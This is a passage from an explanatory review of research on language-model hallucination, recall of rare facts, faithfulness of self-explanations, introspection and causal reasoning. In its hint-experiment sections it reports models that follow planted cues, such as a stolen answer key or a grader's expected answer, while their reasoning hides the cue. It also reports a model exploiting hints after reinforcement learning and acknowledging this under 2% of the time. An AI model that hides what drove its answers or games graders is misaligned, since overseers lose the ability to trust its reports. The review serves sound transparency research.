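| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

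Reverse questions were also harder to answer. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. But when the researchers offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, and they were easier for nine. The models could often recognize a name that they couldn't produce. This qualifies the finding of Berglund and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Those models were trained on invented facts stated in only one order, whereas Wikipedia's facts may also appear elsewhere in the opposite order.

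When models designed to reason did so, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of those that they hadn't stored. This is surprising at first, because a question about where a band first played doesn't require working anything out. The researchers think that reasoning mostly helps a model find a fact, much as people sometimes retrieve a forgotten name by thinking about related things. Reasoning could also make the answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often by luck, but the researchers rule this out as the main cause because reasoning made the models more consistently right across the eight attempts.

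Calderon and colleagues present their findings as a correction to the common view that models get rare facts wrong because they lack them. The correction is substantial for facts in Wikipedia and for the strongest models. The two views are easier to reconcile because the models tested on PopQA and *Head-to-Tail* were older and mostly much weaker. Even in the new study, the smallest Gemma model had failed to store most of the facts.

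Still, the study's scoring rule probably exaggerates the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any task or question about a popular fact and an 80% chance for a rare one, and each result was independent. It would be scored as storing 99% of the popular facts and 96% of the rare ones, but as knowing only 66% and 41%. The same 10-point difference in pass rates would produce a gap of 3 points in storage and 25 in recall.

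Real answers about the same fact are far from independent, so the actual distortion must be smaller. If the measure of storage were mostly noise, reasoning also wouldn't recover so many more of the stored facts than of the others. But a fairer comparison would use the same number of tasks and the same passing rule for both measures.

A model might also guess the answer from clues in the article's text. For example, a hundred words about a band might let a model guess a club that it couldn't have named from memory. The researchers used a language model to screen out facts that were easy to guess, which should reduce this problem, but a different model might still guess some of the facts that remain.

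The biggest limitation is the choice of Wikipedia. Its articles are prominent in training data, and even a little-read article is a public text about a subject somebody thought notable. A stranger's birthday in the minutes of a town meeting is far rarer. The proofs about singletons concern facts of that kind, and a model cannot recall a fact that never appeared in its training text. The relationship between accuracy and model size on AA-Omniscience also suggests that storage capacity still matters for specialist knowledge, at least among models with public weights.

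Whether a model failed to store a fact or failed to recall it is also a separate question from whether it abstains or hallucinates. Fewer than 5% of the responses in the study were partial answers, abstentions or otherwise impossible to grade. So when the models failed to recall a fact, they nearly always stated something false. The prompt told them to give only an answer, which may have discouraged them from expressing doubt.

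### Asking again in other words

A simpler way to look for hidden knowledge is to rephrase a question that the model got wrong. Kim and colleagues use rephrasing to divide hallucinations into two types. If the model gives the right answer to some version of the question, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. If the model never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty at least once, they don't count the error as a hallucination.

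The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two". They know that the story is about Noah but fail to apply that knowledge to the question.

The researchers tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from SimpleQA and from TriviaQA, an older collection of trivia. They used a language model to help write 30 paraphrases of each question. They also varied the instructions, for example by asking for "a concise answer only", and used five settings for how randomly the model picks words. None of the versions contained hints, and a check of the models' probabilities confirmed that the paraphrases made the right answer no more likely on average.

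One extra instruction changed the results dramatically. It asked for the most likely answer but added that the model should say "I don't know" if uncertain. These are the shares of each type of error when the researchers used ten paraphrases:

| Instructions | Semantic illusions | Confabulations | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One instruction also allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

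Nearly all the errors that had looked like confabulations moved into the last column. When invited to, the models could therefore express doubt about most of the facts they couldn't recall. They might not have abstained on the original question, though, because a single expression of uncertainty under any of the conditions is enough to change the label.

The share of semantic illusions, questions that a model can answer but doesn't answer reliably, stayed almost the same. That is more troubling for anyone who relies on such an invitation. Gemma answered only 17% of the rephrasings of a typical one correctly, and Llama 13%, so a user who asked twice would usually get a wrong answer both times.

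A single right answer is also weak evidence of knowledge when there are many attempts. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five settings make 450 versions of a question. A model that picked a random birthday each time would have about a 71% chance of hitting the right one at least once, and the test would then classify its error as a semantic illusion. With ten paraphrases, one instruction and no randomness in the choice of words, that chance falls to about 3%. This is close to the setup Kim and colleagues recommend for everyday use, and they found that labels from ten paraphrases mostly agree with those from all thirty.

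They acknowledge that the test can also err in the opposite direction, by overcounting the facts a model cannot recall. Further rephrasings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on the number of such facts. The model might recall some facts only when it reasons or sees the start of a Wikipedia article, and the test tries neither.

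The two studies' findings on wording can both be true. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely follow Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural versions, ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. In the rephrasing test, however, wording often decides whether an answer is right. A new wording may turn some wrong answers into right ones and an equal number of right answers into wrong ones, which would leave the average unchanged.

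Few researchers draw this distinction, although the two types respond very differently to the same remedy. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers and found that 15% passed the audit's earlier filters on definition and uncertainty and concluded that a model needed outside knowledge or retraining. Most of these papers, 11% of the total, hadn't checked whether the errors would disappear if the question were rephrased.

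The audit also shows that published rates are hard to combine because papers define hallucination differently. About a third counted only confident or plausible errors, 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted conflicts with a source document, and 4% counted contradictions within a response. Of the 24 authors who answered the survey, 19 said that an important way to classify hallucinations is by whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it. The audit covers only papers that use the term in their titles, so it may miss researchers who avoid it because it is ambiguous.

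### Answers that continue over several turns

Someone who asks a chatbot about case law usually wants more than a name or a date, and may ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in such conversations. Each one starts from one of 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and continues for several turns. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then searches the web, opens the cited documents, and checks whether they exist and support what the model wrote.

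Even the best combination in the original study, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Many of the remaining errors involved a real source that didn't support the claim, which a test with one-word answers can't detect. The 30% can't be compared with the rates on AA-Omniscience, because those exclude correct answers.

Errors can also spread within a conversation. Once a model has invented a court case, the invention is part of the context for its next reply, where it looks like any other information. The model may then repeat the false case in later answers or base further claims on it. Testing each question in a fresh session cannot detect this.

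### Leaked questions and faulty marking

A question test can overstate what a model knows if the questions and answers have leaked into its training text. The risk is greater for rare facts, because if a fact appears in only one or two documents, publishing it as a test question may double the number of places where a model can learn it, in exactly the form the test uses. PopQA and SimpleQA have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on their questions and answers.

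Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. Models had had little chance to train on the new public questions by then, so the close match mainly shows that those questions are a fair sample. It also gives Artificial Analysis a baseline. If models start to do better on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage is the likely reason. The private questions could leak too, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers.

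Grading errors can raise or lower scores. Jackson and colleagues compared several models as graders and chose the one that agreed most closely with people. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 grade the same answers, and the two agreed 98.2% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly when it upgraded the graders for several of its tests, which suggests that the old graders had rejected some correct answers.

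Small grading errors like these matter most for the most cautious models. Suppose a grader marks 1% of right answers as wrong. In the earlier example, the model with 700 right answers and 150 wrong ones would be charged with 7 extra errors, which raises its error count by about 5%. The model with 400 right and 24 wrong would be charged with 4, which raises its count by 17%. When two models have hallucination rates of 4% and 5%, the difference may come from the grader.

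The reference answers can be wrong too. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions in SimpleQA had a wrong reference answer or some other fault. If 3% of the reference answers in version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience were wrong, and Fable 5.2 gave the true answer to all of those questions, they would make up about a quarter of its apparent errors. Filtering for hard questions tends to raise the share of faulty ones, because a question looks hard when every model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Artificial Analysis corrected some faults in version 1.1, but it hasn't said how many remain.

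### Whether "hard" means "rare"

Questions about rare facts are often hard, but many questions are hard for other reasons. For example, two questions in AA-Omniscience have answers that are not arbitrary in the way a birthday is. One asks how many arteries enter the lesser pelvis in adult men. Anatomy textbooks cover this thoroughly, and a model could in principle count the arteries one by one. The other asks which type of error JavaScript produces when a program tries to delete a particular kind of property, which anyone with a web browser could find out by running the code.

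A question may also be hard because a well-known wrong answer is easily confused with the right one. Cheang and colleagues found that errors driven by strong associations were more common for popular subjects than for obscure ones. Questions chosen because models fail them will therefore include some about facts that are common in the training text but easy to confuse with others. Requiring a precise answer also makes questions harder. A model that gives the heating value of coke as "25" has learned something about coke, and would score a full point if the question hadn't asked for a decimal place.

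Page views measure rarity more directly, but they count readers rather than texts about the subject. An old battle may have a chapter in hundreds of books but a little-read Wikipedia page, while an actor in a new series may have only a few articles about her but millions of visitors to her page. This weakens the comparison between popular and obscure subjects, though probably not enough to explain differences as large as those in *Head-to-Tail* or in Gemini 3 Pro's recall.

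AA-Omniscience scores are a reasonable guide to how often a model will mislead a professional who asks it for a specialist detail without giving it a search tool, but they don't measure how often the model will invent a date when a family historian asks for a great-grandmother's birthday. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose questions by counting how often each fact appears in the model's training text, which they can do only when the developer makes that text public.

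## Experiments on models' explanations of their own answers

Nobody can write an answer key for a question like "Why did you answer B?", so researchers test a model's explanation by tracing the computation that led to the answer, or by controlling one possible cause of the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that these explanations fail in principle. When a user asks a model to explain its answer, the model generates the explanation token by token, just as it generated the answer. A real description of the mechanism would refer to the weights, internal activity or training data that led to the answer. If the model can't access this information while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it. Asking for the answer and the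 explanation in one prompt doesn't help. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. This false claim was about the case rather than the model's reasoning, but the lawyer had treated the second output as a check on the first.

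Sarkar's argument depends on the model having no access to its earlier computation. But attention can carry information from the answer to the explanation, so the model can access some traces of that computation, and only experiments can determine whether it uses them. An explanation can also be right without such access. If a user asks for a reply in French and later asks why the reply was in French, the model can find the reason in the conversation.

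### Carrying the one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who traced how a familiar name switches off abstention, used the same method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model answered 95, and their graph showed two parallel routes to that answer. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Later features combined the two results to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

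The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

This explanation of why 36 + 59 equals 95 is correct, but it is a false account of what Claude did, because the graph contains no step in which Claude carries a 1. Claude probably gave it because many texts explain addition this way. Claude developed the parallel routes during training because they helped it predict answers, not because a text taught them. A model can therefore learn to add and learn to explain addition separately, so its explanation may not match how it adds.

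One traced sum can't show how often this happens. Claude also gave its answer before its explanation. If it had written out the carrying first, those digits would have been in its context and could have influenced the answer.

### Planting a hint

Unlike tracing, hint experiments need only the text a model writes. Most examine the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer.

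Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice chemistry question. The researchers ask the question again in a fresh session, but add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model still answers A, they set the case aside. If it switches to C, the professor's opinion is the likely cause, since nothing else in the prompt has changed. The researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the professor's influence. If it gives only a chemical argument for C, they count it as unfaithful.

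Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased models by, for example, arranging the right answers in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the bias.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, an open model, 39%. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, the model acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

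*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five hints added text to the question, and together they changed 10,276 answers to the suggested one. The sixth only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list and changed very few answers.

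The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

Many users read only the final answer, which mentions hints far less often than the chain of thought does. In a rough keyword search, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they have recognized. At least some cases could have a simpler explanation, because the prompt asked for one option and a reply that named only that option would not mention the hint.

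### How the judge changes the result

Young scored the same chains of thought in two ways.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
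| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

For the last column, a program searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgment. Three language models then voted on the remaining cases. Claude Sonnet 4 applied a stricter test by checking, in every case, whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then argues for C on other grounds would pass the keyword search but could fail the stricter test.

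Some of the relative rankings change a lot between the two methods, although Young says they are stable. The hint that gives a professor's opinion goes from second least acknowledged to most acknowledged. Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh to first, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. Young's finding that models are less open about social pressure than about cheating therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge.

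Rates from different studies are hard to compare. In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answers, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young's suggested explanations are that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on the hint's content. Young cites an experiment by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

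### Omitting a cause and inventing one

A chain of thought that leaves out the professor misleads by seeming complete, though every statement in it may be true. Claude's description of carrying the one was a hallucination because that step hadn't happened.

Hint experiments don't distinguish these cases well. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look more closely at option C and find an argument that persuades it, so that the argument contributes to the answer. Or the model might choose C because of the professor's opinion and then write an argument that had no influence on its choice, and its chain of thought would get the same score.

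Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports how often 11 models omitted or invented hints in their explanations, based on 9,154 trials. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of trials. When the prompt told them to look for hints, they reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none.

Both numbers are less informative than they seem. The 20.7% covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. An explanation isn't at fault for omitting a hint that had no influence on the answer. The 68.2% comes from a program that searched for words such as "hint" and "notice". Mehta describes no step that removes denials, so the program may have counted a reply such as "I notice no hints" as a report of a hint.

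Researchers can look for invented causes more directly by asking a model to name a cause and then removing it. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested two versions of the open model Tulu-2 this way. The models judged the sentiment of short messages and named the word that mattered most. The researchers then blanked out that word and asked for a new judgment in a separate session. The judgment changed in only 12% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version and 13% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

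The models didn't necessarily name the wrong word in the other cases. In "I hate this awful weather", removing either "hate" or "awful" leaves a negative message, even though both words contributed to the judgment. Doi and colleagues also tested every word to find the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the original judgment. Blanking out that word changed the judgment in 34% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, which is probably close to the best possible score for a one-word answer. Blanking out the words the models chose changed the judgment somewhat more than a third as often.

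Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, list other problems with deletion tests. A model may keep predicting a sentiment after every emotional word is deleted, because it relies on knowledge stored in its parameters. It may refuse to answer if the edited text looks unnatural. Even removing a comma can change an answer, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the deleted word's meaning mattered.

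### When runs vary

Chance makes it harder to establish what a model would have answered without a particular cause, because even the same prompt can produce different answers. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, works out what "would have answered" means in that case. Let x be the actual prompt, y the actual answer, x\* a different prompt and y\* a possible answer to it. Then

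P(the answer would have been y\*, given x, y and x\*) = P(y\* | x\*)

The right-hand side doesn't contain y, so the model's original answer gives no information about what it would have answered to the other prompt. Researchers can therefore run the other prompt many times and count the answers. Beckers contrasts this with an approach that favors alternative answers close to the original. That approach is useful for some purposes, but it makes influential differences between prompts harder to find.

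Comparing one run with a hint to one run without it can mislead researchers. Suppose a model answers C 30% of the time whether or not the prompt contains the hint, so the hint has no effect. If the researchers run each prompt once, the model will appear to switch to C in 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of the pairs. The researchers would then mark the model down for not mentioning a hint that did nothing. Running each prompt many times would show that the two rates are equal.

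Young reduced this problem by turning off random sampling, but couldn't guarantee identical outputs from models running on other companies' servers. Accidental switches would distort the results most for weak hints. The reminder of an earlier answer changed about 11% of answers, compared with 54% for the stolen answer key. If 2% of answers switched to the suggested option by accident, they would make up almost a fifth of the switches counted for the reminder but only about 4% of those counted for the answer key. Since a correct explanation of an accidental switch wouldn't mention the hint, these switches could account for some of the reminder's low score.

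Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measuring variation between runs and sensitivity to wording in their own right. They also point out that asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer.

### A reset button that does nothing

Models also make statements about their own condition, such as "I'm uncertain" or "I'm stuck". Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such statements stay the same when only the wording that describes the situation changes.

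Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, they rated their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In some runs they could use a tool that was described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to a neutral state, but did neither. In other runs they had a tool that only checked the system's status. Each model did ten runs with each tool.

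| Model | Change in reported strain after the "reset" | Change after the status check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Reported strain fell by an average of 1.17 points across 283 uses of the false reset. The comparison with the status check matters because a model might use the reset when its rating is unusually high, and the rating might then fall anyway. The difference between the two tools was clear across all four models together, but it was borderline for Grok 4 and not statistically significant for GPT-5.1.

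Most of the effect came from the tool's description. When Szeider kept the description but made the tool's reply more neutral, strain fell about as much as before. An instruction to ignore the soothing language and report only on progress didn't remove the effect in Gemini or Grok. Claude never used the reset when given that instruction.

Sarkar's argument implies that a model merely continuing the story would report less strain after a reset. Szeider points out that the description might instead have changed the model's internal state, which the model then reported accurately, as a patient may feel less pain after taking a sugar pill. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because nobody measured the models' internal activity. In either case, a lower rating didn't mean that the task was going better. The models were also reporting a condition rather than explaining an answer,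 so the result is only indirect evidence about the reasons models give for their answers.

### Signs of access to internal states

If a model's explanations of itself relied only on information available to everyone, another model with the same information should predict its behavior equally well. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024) by training one model to predict its own responses and training a second on the same record of the first model's behavior. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second did.

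Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this advantage suggests the models have information that outsiders lack. But the models had special training, and a model could predict its own response by effectively working it out in advance, without representing how it reaches its responses. For example, it might correctly predict that it will answer 95 to an addition problem without being able to tell that it doesn't carry the one.

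An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) comes closer to testing whether models can report the reasons for their decisions. The researchers trained models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different features. The models could then report those weights accurately, though they could not have guessed random weights from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored this knowledge about themselves during training rather than observed their decisions as they made them.

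In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered models' internal activity directly. To get a vector for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity when a prompt asked about dust and subtracted the model's average activity for other words. Lindsey then told Claude that researchers could inject thoughts into its processing, added the vector to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

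At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. A detection counted only if Claude reported it before writing the concept's name, so it couldn't have noticed the concept by reading its own output. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions didn't make Claude answer "yes" more often, which is evidence against a general bias toward agreement.

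Even the successful replies contained details that nobody could verify, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense". Failures were far more common. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean", and Claude denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

Another of Lindsey's experiments found evidence of the access that Sarkar says is missing. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply, and Claude later described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also added a "bread" vector to Claude's activity from before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so Claude's explanation must have depended partly on its earlier internal activity. Claude's claim that the word was intentional was still false, because Lindsey had chosen it.

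### Replications and a stricter test

Other researchers have reproduced the detection of injected concepts in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists a replication by Vogel in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and a test by Godet in which a model performed above chance without having to answer "yes" or "no". *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept into another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first turn of the conversation. The model could still detect the injection afterward from traces in its stored intermediate results.

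Singh and colleagues also reproduced the basic result in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, then made the test harder. In some trials they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a particular concept. When the models could choose only between an injected thought and no interference, they often reported an injected thought in these trials. When "manipulated text" was also an option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no interference".

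The models may therefore detect something unusual without detecting that someone has altered their internal activity. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) finds that detection in open models depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, but that some detection remains after controls for a bias toward "yes". According to Singh and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the injected concept. Such a vague signal wouldn't help a model determine whether the second paragraph or the fourth led to its answer.

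Singh and colleagues compare these results with research on people. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that people often make up explanations for their own behavior, and later psychologists found that some apparent self-knowledge came from simple cues such as familiarity. Singh and colleagues argue that researchers will need evidence from inside models, because different mechanisms can produce identical reports.

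### Training models to give faithful explanations

No dataset of true self-explanations exists, and one made for one model would be wrong for another that reaches its answers differently. Researchers therefore have to derive the training signal from each model's own behavior.

Doi and colleagues used the influential words they had found by deletion to train each Tulu-2 model to name its influential word, blank it out, or replace it with one that would change the answer. Across three tasks, scores improved in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation. On sentiment, the share of named words whose removal changed the judgment rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger. These scores are close to the approximate ceilings of 34% and 30%. Training on one type of explanation also improved the others, so the models had learned more than a format.

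In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for mentioning what influenced their answers and leaving out what didn't. In one example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If saying that Jordan "secretly" stayed late changes the answer to wanting to take credit, the model's explanation should mention "secretly"; otherwise, it should leave the word out.

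The model gets a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an inserted word that changed its answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used equal numbers of insertions that changed the answer and insertions that didn't, so always mentioning the word would earn the reward only half the time. The main score is the correlation, over a whole set of questions, between whether the word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

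For randomly inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If a model mentions the word in half its explanations, M and I then agree in about 77% and 70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For inserted opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, the researchers report correlations of 0.66 and 0.61. They report the same two scores for a different training method, so at least one pair may be a mistake.

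That other method used ordinary fine-tuning to teach the models to predict, with a "yes" or "no", whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became much better at this when the insertion was a random word, but they still tended to write in their explanations that the word had no effect. A model can evidently learn about its own behavior without using that information when it explains an answer.

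Cheah and colleagues computed I only once, from the models' behavior before training. If training changed which insertions influenced a model, the reward could have encouraged it to describe how it behaved before training. Some of the improvement may also have come from the models' answers changing to fit the original values of I. The explanations also became shorter, which lowers the risk of naming a false cause but gives readers less to check.

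The training worked on new sets of questions but transferred poorly between types of influence. Llama reached a correlation of only 0.18 on opinions after training on random words, and Qwen didn't show this transfer. Cheah and colleagues didn't test whether a second model, trained on the same records, could identify the influences equally well. The trained models may have learned only which kinds of insertion tend to change their answers, as an observer could. That would still help someone audit a model for a known bias, but would be less useful for finding an influence that nobody had thought to include in training.

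## Tests of causal and counterfactual reasoning

An explanation of an event in the world, like a model's explanation of its own answer, implies something about what would have happened otherwise. Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines*, give the example of someone who says she was late because she missed the bus. This implies that she would have been on time if she had caught it, but nobody can observe that outcome. Support for the explanation has to come from other data, and some kinds of data can't provide it, no matter how much is available.

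### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes them as a hierarchy of probabilities. For a medical treatment, they are:

- Seeing, or association: P(recovery | treated), the share of treated patients who recover.
- Doing, or intervention: P(recovery | do(treated)), the share who would recover if someone treated every patient, regardless of what usually determines who gets the treatment.
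- Imagining, or counterfactuals: the probability that a patient who had the treatment and recovered would also have recovered without it.

Seeing and doing can give opposite answers. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and its doctors treat 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones. These are the recovery rates:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40% | 20% |
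| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |
| All patients, in the hospital's records | 50% | 68% |
| All patients, if the doctors tossed a coin to decide whom to treat | 65% | 50% |

In the records, treated patients do worse, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. With coin tosses, both groups would contain equal numbers of severe and mild cases, and the benefit of the treatment would be visible. Someone who knows how ill each patient was can get the same result without an experiment:

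P(recovery | do(treated)) = P(recovery | treated, severe) × P(severe) + P(recovery | treated, mild) × P(mild) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65

This is correct only if nothing besides severity influences both treatment and recovery. The records can't establish that, so the assumption has to come from knowledge of how the hospital works.

### What a perfect experiment leaves open

Even an ideal experiment doesn't answer questions about imagining. Consider a different treatment in two possible worlds:

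| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the patients | Always recover | Recover only if treated |
| The other half | Never recover | Recover only if untreated |
| Recovery among treated patients in a randomized trial | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery among untreated patients in the trial | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a treated patient who recovered would have recovered untreated | 100% | 0% |

In world A, a treated patient who recovered belongs to the half who always recover, so the treatment did nothing for her. The treatment caused her recovery in world B, where she belongs to the half who recover only if treated. The trial gives the same result in both worlds, and enrolling more patients would only make the estimate of the 50% recovery rate more precise.

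A blood test that distinguished the two halves could help, because researchers could then run a separate trial on each half. In world B, one trial would show 100% recovery with treatment and none without, while in world A the treatment would make no difference in either trial.

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2022. For almost all causal systems, data from a lower level are not enough to answer every question at a higher level without added assumptions, such as the one about severity.

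The theorem applies to doctors as much as to language models. Someone who has only the trial's results can't know whether the treatment cured this patient. A model that confidently claimed that it did would be hallucinating even in world B, where the claim is true, because nothing available to the model supports it.

### The claim that models are "causal parrots"

Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models can talk about causes without reasoning about them. The training text contains many causal statements, such as "smoking causes cancer," and a model can learn which of these statements go together as it learns any other pattern in text. Zečević and colleagues offered their central claim as a conjecture, though *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Chang, 2026) describes the argument as a formal proof.

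Other researchers base the claim on the theorem. According to *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, any system that learns only from observational data, including virtually all current language models, is provably restricted to seeing. Chang defends the narrower claim that a model trained only to predict text can't reliably answer questions about doing when the text doesn't explicitly represent the causal structure.

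The theorem would limit a model to learning associations only if its training text contained nothing but passive observations. A model only reads, but its text includes reports of randomized trials, repair manuals and descriptions of mechanisms. The sentence "Half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the controls" gives information about the effect of a treatment, even to a reader who has never run a trial. Medical students learn most of what they know about treatments this way.

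In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell which of two variables causes the other with 97% accuracy. They also reported 92% accuracy on counterfactual questions. But as Chang notes, they acknowledged that the models ignored the actual data and worked from descriptions of the variables. A model could correctly answer that altitude affects temperature because it had read so, which makes these scores compatible with the conjecture.

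Another reply is that many models now act and see the results. Chang proves that an action gives true information about doing if the agent's choice alone sets a variable's value, independently of the variable's usual causes. An agent that changes one line of a program and reruns it normally meets this condition. The hospital's doctors don't, because they decide whom to treat based on how ill the patients are. Acting still doesn't answer questions about imagining, since the trial in worlds A and B was a perfect experiment and left those questions unanswered.

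These replies show that a model can have information about causes. Whether it uses that information is an empirical question.

### High scores and shortcuts on CLadder

Early tests supported the skeptics' view. For Corr2Cause (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues wrote puzzles that state which variables correlate and ask whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved. If C caused either of them, A and B would correlate, so both must be causes of C. The 17 models they tested scored close to chance. Fine-tuning helped, but the improvement didn't hold when the variables' names and the wording were changed.

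Jin and another group of colleagues also created CLadder (2023), which covers all three of Pearl's levels. A program chooses a causal diagram, a type of question and some probabilities, calculates the answer, and writes out a yes-or-no word problem. GPT-4 originally scored 62% according to *Caliper* (2026) and 64% according to Chang, while guessing would score about 50%.

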